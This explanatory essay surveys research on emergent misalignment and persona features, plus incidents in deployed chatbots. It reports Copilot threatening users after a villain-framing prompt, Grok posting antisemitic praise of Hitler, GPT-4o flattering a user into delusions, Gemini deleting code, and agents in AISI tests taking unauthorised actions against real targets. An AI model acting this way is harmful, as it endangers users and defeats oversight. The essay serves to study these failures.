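Several research groups have trained models to misbehave in one narrow way, for example by giving wrong advice about car maintenance, and then checked what else changed. If a network already contains characters, training on a few thousand bad answers might bring out one who is bad in many other ways. But the training could also teach the network a general tendency towards harm that belongs to no character, or only a habit of answering badly when a request resembles the training examples.

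Asking a second question in the same conversation could help show whether an answer reflects a character or a general tendency. But researchers have mostly scored single answers to separate prompts, so the evidence for characters has to come from elsewhere.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers on many subjects after further training on computer code with hidden security flaws. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model's answers expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, although its training examples contained nothing of the kind. The rate of malicious answers was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that the team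 had chosen in advance.

In a control, users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report in *Inoculation Prompting* that this context reduced the broader misbehaviour. This result favours the character explanation over a simple habit of writing bad code. An assistant is deceiving someone when it hides flaws in a customer's program, but is only being helpful when it gives flawed code to a teacher who asked for it.

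Training on material other than code can also produce the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. They asked the copies 44 questions that might elicit harmful responses. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Incorrect answers had a similar effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the misbehaviour isn't just a result of safety training wearing off.

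Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. In the earlier experiments, another model had written the bad examples on instruction, and the trained model might have copied traces of malice from their wording. A reward is a number, so it has no wording to copy. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its written reasoning, whereas the models that had learned to give wrong advice sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

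The effect is less reliable in open-weight models, at least when the training examples are code. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, had both complete 240 neutral sentences, and scored the completions from 0 to 10 for how well-intentioned they were. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored significantly lower after insecure code than after secure code in both training runs. The gaps were 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.0 and 1.2 points for the Qwen model. Three other models scored significantly lower in only one run.

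Smaller models can become misaligned too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. All four became misaligned, giving harmful answers to between 17% and 35% of questions, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice. Insecure code therefore seems to be a comparatively weak trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a similar contrast within Qwen3 32B, whose misalignment rate was 0% after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on bad medical advice.

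They also found that models learned the task before they became malicious. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, with no significant loss of good behaviour. On average across the affected runs, stopping at the last safe point preserved 93% of the skill. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training updates the odds of each character by Bayes's rule. By step 8 the model had trained on about 1,000 examples of insecure code. If each were even slightly more typical of a villain than of a decent assistant, the model should have been acting as the villain long before then. Real training follows the rule only loosely, but a theory of characters should eventually explain the delay.

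### A feature that responds to villains

Wang and colleagues studied what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They trained it on a sample of GPT-4o's pre-training text and obtained 2.1 million features. They then ranked the features by how much their activity rose after harmful training, and steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 to see which caused misbehaviour.

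The most effective feature was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active when a user tries to get around a model's restrictions by having the model play someone else. Steering GPT-4o towards this feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it reduced their misbehaviour. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model tested from every aligned one.

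These results are good evidence that harmful training uses something the network learned from human writing about bad people, but weaker evidence that it selects one particular villain. If training selects characters, it seems to select different characters for different datasets. Several of the other nine most effective features respond to sarcasm or satire, and the mix of active features depended on the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice activated the sarcasm features and led to more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or violating privacy. Steering GPT-4o with any single feature did not reproduce the pattern of misbehaviour of any trained model.

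Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Harmful training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role play, and weakened those for refusals and assistant identity. Steering the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, with one feature made 62% of its answers harmful, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Randomly chosen features that had also become more active hardly ever had this effect, so the effect depended on what the feature represented.

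They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

This makes some sense under the character explanation, because a cruel answer in the Assistant's turn is direct evidence about who the Assistant is, while a story about a tyrant is mainly evidence about the tyrant. Another possible explanation is that something in the phrasing of machine-written text causes the effect. The experiment can't rule this out because it changed the format and the writer together. Training on cruel answers that people wrote in a question-and-answer format would help separate the two explanations.

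Harmful training also seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that misbehaved after training on insecure code and suppressed almost all the misbehaviour by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the misbehaviour to 0.5%, although the insecure code had nothing to do with health. Such a quick recovery looks more like a return to an existing character than relearning how to behave.

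However, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that an apparent recovery can come from a superficial difference in the data. They trained Qwen2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The misaligned model recovered within 40 safe examples and stayed well behaved even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misbehave a second time. The result from Wang and colleagues may still hold, because this study tested only one model and used different data. Still, a quick recovery is no longer convincing evidence of a switch between characters unless the safe and risky answers are matched in length.

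### Misbehaviour close to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer the most developed alternative in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the more a new prompt resembles a model's harmful training examples, the more the model misbehaves. Before any harmful training, they measured this resemblance by comparing the network's activations for each of 822 user prompts with its average activations for the training prompts. They then trained six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and scored how harmful the answers were.

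After harmful training, prompts further from the training examples got less harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the training. Changing the format of the examples, such as by rewriting bad medical advice as computer functions or insecure code as requests for advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. If the network had learned only that the Assistant is a bad person, the format shouldn't have mattered so much.

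They also compared models given harmful training with models that were only prompted to be evil. If harmful training brought in an evil character, the two should misbehave on similar prompts. But for the prompted models, the average correlation between distance and harm was only −0.08. That average is less informative than it looks, because it combines −0.66 for one model with +0.69 for another. The correlations also come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so they overstate how well distance predicts harm in any single answer.

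The same experiments are evidence against a single internal direction shared by all harmful training. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the medical direction was unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. If all harmful training changed a network in the same way, removing the insecure-code direction should also have reduced misaligned answers. The toxic-persona feature was active in all of the misaligned versions of GPT-4o, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the Olmo results, since two directions can share a feature and still differ greatly.

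The pattern that Li and colleagues found with distance doesn't rule out characters either. In the mixture formula, an author's weight depends on the context, so training could teach a network to bring in a villain mainly when a request resembles the ones the villain answered. That version would predict the pattern, but it gives up the simplest form of the theory, in which harmful training changes the Assistant's character everywhere, and most of its predictions then come from the measure of distance. Asking several questions in one conversation would help distinguish a selected character from a habit tied to certain requests, because the character should stay bad when the conversation moves to a distant subject, while the habit should fade.

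### Giving the model an excuse

Inoculation prompting tests the character explanation by changing what the training examples imply about the Assistant. Tan and colleagues left the harmful answers unchanged but put an instruction before each one, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." After training, they tested the model without the instruction.

The character explanation predicts that this will help. Suppose a malicious assistant starts with a weight of 1% and hides a flaw in its code half the time, while a decent one does so 2% of the time. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 25, so the malicious assistant's weight rises to 20% after one example and 86% after two. Now suppose the prompt tells the assistant to be malicious, and a decent but obedient one would comply half the time. Both are then equally likely to write the flawed program, so the flaw is no longer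 evidence of malice and the malicious assistant's weight stays at 1%.

In GPT-4.1, the instruction sharply reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, on examples of cheating on tasks, and on data that expressed only unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, Schreiber and Goldstein report a drop from about 20% to 3%. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, and still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent.

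The meaning of the instruction mattered. If the model had learned to be malicious only when it saw the extra text, any distinctive text should have worked, but a meaningless string gave no protection. Neither did a placebo that resembled a successful prompt but mentioned writing code without mentioning flaws. The researchers also taught a small model that a character called Alice writes in capital letters and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

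Tan and colleagues favour a more general account, in which the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the network as a whole to change. This account doesn't require characters, and it also covers their simplest experiment, where they trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. Speaking Spanish isn't a sign of bad character, so inoculation can't depend on moral character alone.

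One result suggests that inoculation doesn't fully protect the Assistant's character. Inoculated models could still give broadly malicious answers when told that they write insecure code, although that prompt doesn't ask for malice and appeared in no training example. The link between insecure code and malice had evidently survived the training and was only harder to trigger. An inoculated model can therefore pass an ordinary test and still misbehave when a user happens to mention a subject that triggers it.

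### Thirty-six questionnaire answers

Researchers studying emergent misalignment start with bad conduct and look for a bad character, whereas Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) started with character in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The Dark Triad is three antisocial traits that psychologists measure in the general population: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers first gave questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games to 318 people, of whom 277 had complete data for the main analysis. All three traits were associated with low concern for other people's feelings and with pleasure at their suffering.

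They then trained seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, to answer established personality questionnaires as an extreme scorer would. The training set for Machiavellianism had only 36 items. The researchers balanced the answers between strong agreement and strong disagreement, so that a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing. They also trained "light" versions on the opposite answers. The table gives average scores from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training sets.

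| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

Every set of answers raised all three traits, and every trained version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained to show. Narcissistic answers raised narcissism by 1.04 points but psychopathy by 1.20, and Machiavellian answers raised psychopathy more than psychopathic answers did. This looks more like a general antisocial shift than the selection of a narcissistic or psychopathic character. But the three traits tend to occur together in people, so a model that had learned about real people should link them too.

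Some details matched particular human profiles. Narcissistic people scored higher on recognising others' emotions, and so did the narcissistic models, which also told the most lies in a game about sharing money. This resemblance is weaker than it seems, because the researchers' statistical model predicted narcissism in people less accurately than guessing the average would. Willingness to do harm for a greater good did not match the human pattern. In people it was linked specifically to Machiavellianism, but all three kinds of training increased it in models, raising the share of such dilemmas in which they accepted the harm from 50% to between 67% and 71%.

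A rival explanation is that the models learned only to describe themselves as nasty. The training examples were all self-descriptions, and Han and colleagues found that changing how a model describes itself doesn't necessarily change what it does. The dilemmas provide some evidence against this explanation, because Machiavellian models endorsed harm in 54% of cases where it was wrong by any ordinary standard, up from 22% before training. But those answers were also hypothetical, and none of the tests gave a model the chance to take something real.

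Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, found three features inside Llama 3.3 70B that were more active when the model answered questionnaires as a villain than as a kind person. Steering the model with these features raised its average score for harmful choices in everyday scenarios from 1.38 to 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. It became more likely to exploit a colleague's mistake or take credit for a team's work, but no more likely to deceive. One feature mainly affected exploitation, while another also affected aggression and callousness.

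If antisocial tendencies are separable, training could make a model exploitative without making it a liar, a combination that is less common in people. The finding about deception is doubtful, however, because the main deception game may be unable to detect deception at all. Prompting the model to be Machiavellian moved most of the other measures close to their maximum but left its answers in this game exactly the same. Fine-tuned models in the earlier study did lie more in a similar game.

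### Adding text about AI systems to pre-training

All of these experiments changed a model that already existed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens of text, and varied the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added about 1% machine-written documents to the ordinary text. These included news articles, research papers and science fiction in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions, and the systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

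The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was something like deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Some questions matched situations in the added documents. Others came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents about those questions.

| Training text | Bad choices, matching questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
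|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Picking at random would give 50%, so the 51% shows only that the model no longer leaned towards the better option, not that it had acquired a malicious character. Text about good AI had a much larger effect, which extended to situations the documents didn't cover, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers. It had learned either how AI systems behave or a broader preference for whichever option sounds more ethical. Asking the same models what a ruthless businessman would choose could help tell these apart, since a model that had learned only about AI systems should still expect the businessman to choose badly.

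The documents added in this experiment created a character more than they selected an existing one. They described what AI systems do, and the model applied that description when told that it was an AI system. Dearnaley's proposal to add a trillion tokens about selfless AI relies on the same process, at nearly 200 times the scale.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text made bad choices 34% of the time, and the one trained with text about good AI did so 9% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25, so post-training did not simply overwhelm the effect of the original text, as the forum commenter evhub expected. But this was a weak test. The safety examples in the post-training were mostly about users making harmful requests, so they did little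 to train the kinds of choice that the questions measured. A company's post-training would also be much more extensive, and the researchers could afford only one training run of each kind.

The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up making fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to find and correct in post-training. When they added such text only near the end of pre-training, the harm could persist. A theory in which each document adds a fixed amount of weight to a good or a bad character can't explain why the order matters, because Bayes's rule gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence.

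Text about good AI also failed to protect the models against emergent misalignment. A better starting character might not be enough because making a malicious assistant rarer at the start only slightly raises the number of harmful examples needed to bring it out, and the usual training sets contain about 6,000. Similarly, a few more villainous lines in a prompt can bring out a much rarer villain.

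## Conduct of released systems

Released chatbots have also started to behave like somebody else, but unlike in the training experiments, nobody planned the change and there were no unchanged models for comparison. Users' records still often show what came just before the change, and we can ask whether the new speaker resembled a character from human writing.

### Bing and the shadow self

In February 2023 Microsoft let journalists and other testers try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Understanding AI. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day and later described the conversation in an interview with Thompson (2023). Roose first asked which abilities the chatbot wished it had, and they discussed its limitations. Then he explained Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of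 the mind where people hide their desires, and asked the chatbot about its own. It replied with a monologue about the destructive things its shadow self would do.

At other points it wrote that it wanted to steal nuclear secrets and release a deadly virus. It spent the last third of the conversation declaring its love for Roose, and Fortune (2023) reports that it told him his wife didn't love him. It also called itself Sydney, the developers' code name for the project.

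The question about the shadow self explains much of the menace. Anyone who read that question in a story about a computer would expect a sinister answer, and a network trained on such stories should be likely to produce one. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, likens the conversation to improvised theatre, where performers build on whatever their partners offer. But Roose hadn't offered romance, so the declarations of love need another explanation. A machine that resents its rules and falls in love with a human is a familiar character in science fiction, and the model may have been reproducing that character throughout the conversation, although this explanation is easy to give after the fact.

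*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week of testing, reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or respond in a tone its designers hadn't intended. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that it sometimes reflected the user's tone. We would expect the model to reflect the user's tone under the mixture formula.

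The idea that the chatbot reflected its users doesn't explain everything it did that month. When one user asked where the film *Avatar 2* was showing, Bing insisted that the year was 2022. The user corrected it, and Bing accused the user of being rude and demanded an apology. According to Thompson, the user had only given the right year. Bing's reply was more like that of someone losing an argument on a forum than a reflection of the user.

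Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to 11 replies and then to five, before it began to relax the limit. But a chatbot can leave its usual character after a single message. In February 2024 a Reddit user told Microsoft's chatbot, by then called Copilot, that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and the legal duty to worship it, and asked whether they could keep using its old name. Neither the name nor the duty was real. Understanding AI reports that Copilot typically responded by adopting the name, claiming to be the user's master, and threatening torture and death for people who objected. The prompt described the villain almost completely, so the case is good evidence that context can make a chatbot act like a villain, but poor evidence that Copilot tended to do so without such a prompt.

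A long conversation can also go wrong without hostility. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, began discussing pi with GPT-4o. Over several weeks the chatbot encouraged him to believe that his homemade mathematics could break all known encryption and make him a millionaire. Understanding AI suggests that each flattering reply became part of the context and made the next one more likely. It adds that we can't be sure this explains what happened to Brooks, although models did move away from the Assistant end of the Assistant axis in simulated conversations about AI consciousness and depression.

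We can't infer from such cases how often a chatbot misbehaves, because people share the strangest conversations and journalists write about them. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and one in a million turns hostile. That would produce ten alarming transcripts a day for people to share, even if nearly all users found the chatbot polite. Roose also spent two hours deliberately testing what the chatbot would say, which most users don't do.

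### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X through the account @grok. On 8 July 2025 the account began posting antisemitic comments, praise for Hitler and graphic descriptions of rape.

xAI apologised in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. The company blamed an update to code that ran before the model received its input. For 16 hours, outdated code had made the account "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. According to Understanding AI, the update added instructions to tell it like it is, not to fear offending people who are politically correct, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to keep the conversation engaging. The Decoder reports that the faulty instructions also led Grok to mirror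 the tone of posts on X.

The statement describes the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". This has some support, since the Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not start praising Hitler. But the instructions that Understanding AI quotes don't mention Hitler, and an employee whose boss asked for blunt, sceptical and entertaining replies would not normally start praising him. The network had learned which kinds of writers tend to reply in that style to the kind of post it was given, and one of them was the extremist troll, a familiar character on social media. So the update may have determined which character appeared, but the network had to be capable of writing as that character.

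The character wasn't stable at first, and it reversed itself more easily than a committed extremist would have. The YouTuber Aric Floyd, quoted in Understanding AI, observed that early in the day Grok praised Hitler when users baited it, then called him a genocidal monster when they asked a follow-up question.

Later, a user asked whether Grok would rather be called MechaHitler or GigaJew, and it chose MechaHitler. The reply drew a lot of attention, and Grok began using the name in other conversations. Understanding AI describes a feedback loop as plausible, because Grok could read a live feed of posts on X. Suppose, for illustration, that one reply in 20 is extreme and that users share an extreme reply 50 times as often as an ordinary one. Extreme replies would then make up 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.95), or 72%, of the shares. A model that learned how Grok talks from those posts would infer that Grok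 is usually extreme.

The website's version of Grok, which had no such feedback from users of X, behaved normally. But according to xAI, the faulty update didn't affect that version either, so we can't tell from its behavior whether the loop mattered. The Decoder reports that the revised instructions told Grok to assume bias both in the media and on X. Since xAI kept the distrust of the media and extended it to X, the company presumably thought users' posts were the bigger problem.

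Outsiders have to rely heavily on the company's account. A chatbot's standing instructions are often secret, and xAI did not promise to publish the new ones until after the incident. A few days before the incident, Musk had also announced an update that would "significantly" improve Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. If that update changed the network as well, the added instructions may be only part of the cause.

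### Gemini's despair

The change in Google's Gemini came after repeated failure, without provocation. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes a user who left Gemini alone to fix a program. In the log he found afterwards, Gemini first expressed cautious optimism. Two attempts later it called itself an absolute fool, and after several more it wrote that it was defeated. It then made over 20 further attempts, with increasingly gloomy comments, and finally wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row.

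Other users had similar experiences. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reports a case from June 2025 in which Gemini wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted, then deleted the code it had written.

Gemini has described itself in words that fit a human programmer better than a computer program. It wrote that it was a broken man, that it was going to have a stroke, and that it had disgraced its family and profession. PC Gamer and a commenter cited by Engadget suggest that it learned this language from programmers who complain online when their code won't work.

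Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, blamed an "infinite looping bug". That could explain the 86 repetitions, which hardly any programmer would type. Once a sentence has appeared ten times in a row, the most likely continuation may well be the same sentence again, no matter who is supposed to be writing. A looping bug doesn't explain why Gemini's output had become so despondent before the repetition started.

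Programmers' complaints are probably not the whole cause, since other companies' models learn from much the same text and show far less distress. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models puzzles and questions and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. A second model scored the distress in each response from 0 to 10. Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, was the most distressed. Over eight attempts at an impossible puzzle, the average score of its 27-billion-parameter version rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and more than 70% of these conversations reached a score of at least 5. Gemini also showed raised levels of distress. For every model tested from another developer, including versions of Claude, GPT and Grok, fewer than 1% of conversations reached a score of 5.

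Soligo and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They gave each model the opening of an answer and scored how it continued. The base models were fairly similar, and all sometimes wrote distressed continuations. Post-training made distress more common in Gemma and less common in the other two. When the opening was neutral, the post-trained Gemma introduced strong distress in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

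All these models probably learned to imitate a despairing programmer from human writing, while post-training determined how often they did so. The three researchers could not test Gemini's base version. All three have ties to Anthropic, which competes with Google, and they used a Claude model to score the responses, but an OpenAI model gave similar scores to a sample of them.

Nobody has shown which part of post-training is responsible. One possibility is that Google rewarded its models both for deferring to users and for anxiously checking their own work, and that an insecure character best fits both behaviors. Reinforcement learning could also have added a persistence that did not come from the people whose words the models learned. A programmer who had declared himself defeated would probably stop for the night, but training that rewards a model only for a working program encourages it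 to keep trying. This explanation is speculative, since the experiment did not examine reinforcement learning.

The same researchers trained Gemma with DPO on 280 pairs of calm and distressed answers to number puzzles. The share of responses with strong distress fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, including those without puzzles. But when the retrained model had to continue an extremely distressed response from near its end, 38% of its continuations were still strongly distressed, about as many as for the base model. This is what we would expect if the training had made the despairing character less likely to appear without changing what he writes once he does. Measurements inside the network fit that explanation less well, because they showed weaker signs of negative emotion even while the retrained model was processing very distressed text.

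### How often copies of one model differ

The tests on Gemma also show how often strong distress occurs, which screenshots can't. Up to 30% of the eight-attempt conversations never reached it, although the same network generated every conversation at temperature 1 and under the same kind of pressure. A user who had one of the milder conversations would have thought Gemma fairly calm.

Autonomous agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, can also behave differently from run to run. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it had set agents the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The agents did so while trying to complete the challenge, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue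 again*.

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the tests covered seven models, so the 10 runs out of 122 with unauthorised actions aren't a rate for copies of one model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AlgeriaTech, a less established source, says 43 of the runs used Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions must have come from one or two runs, which leaves eight or nine for Mythos 5, or about a fifth of those 43. In the other four fifths, Mythos 5 attempted the same challenge without taking any unauthorised action.

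The model may behave like a crowd in which a fifth of the members are reckless, or every copy may have the same moderate tendency to break rules. If the 17 forbidden actions had been scattered at random over 43 runs, about 14 runs would have contained at least one, but only eight or nine did. This clustering is slight evidence that each run settled into a cautious or a reckless character. But one plan can require several forbidden steps, which would produce the same clustering even if every run had the same character.

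These rates don't apply to the products customers use. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither model is commercially available in the form the institute tested, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its misuse filters.

The agents' stated motive doesn't reveal much about their character either. They were trying to finish a task, while the familiar criminal hacker usually wants money, revenge or admiration. Some human contestants also cheat to finish a task, but reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks could produce the same behaviour in a network that had never read about hackers or cheating contestants.
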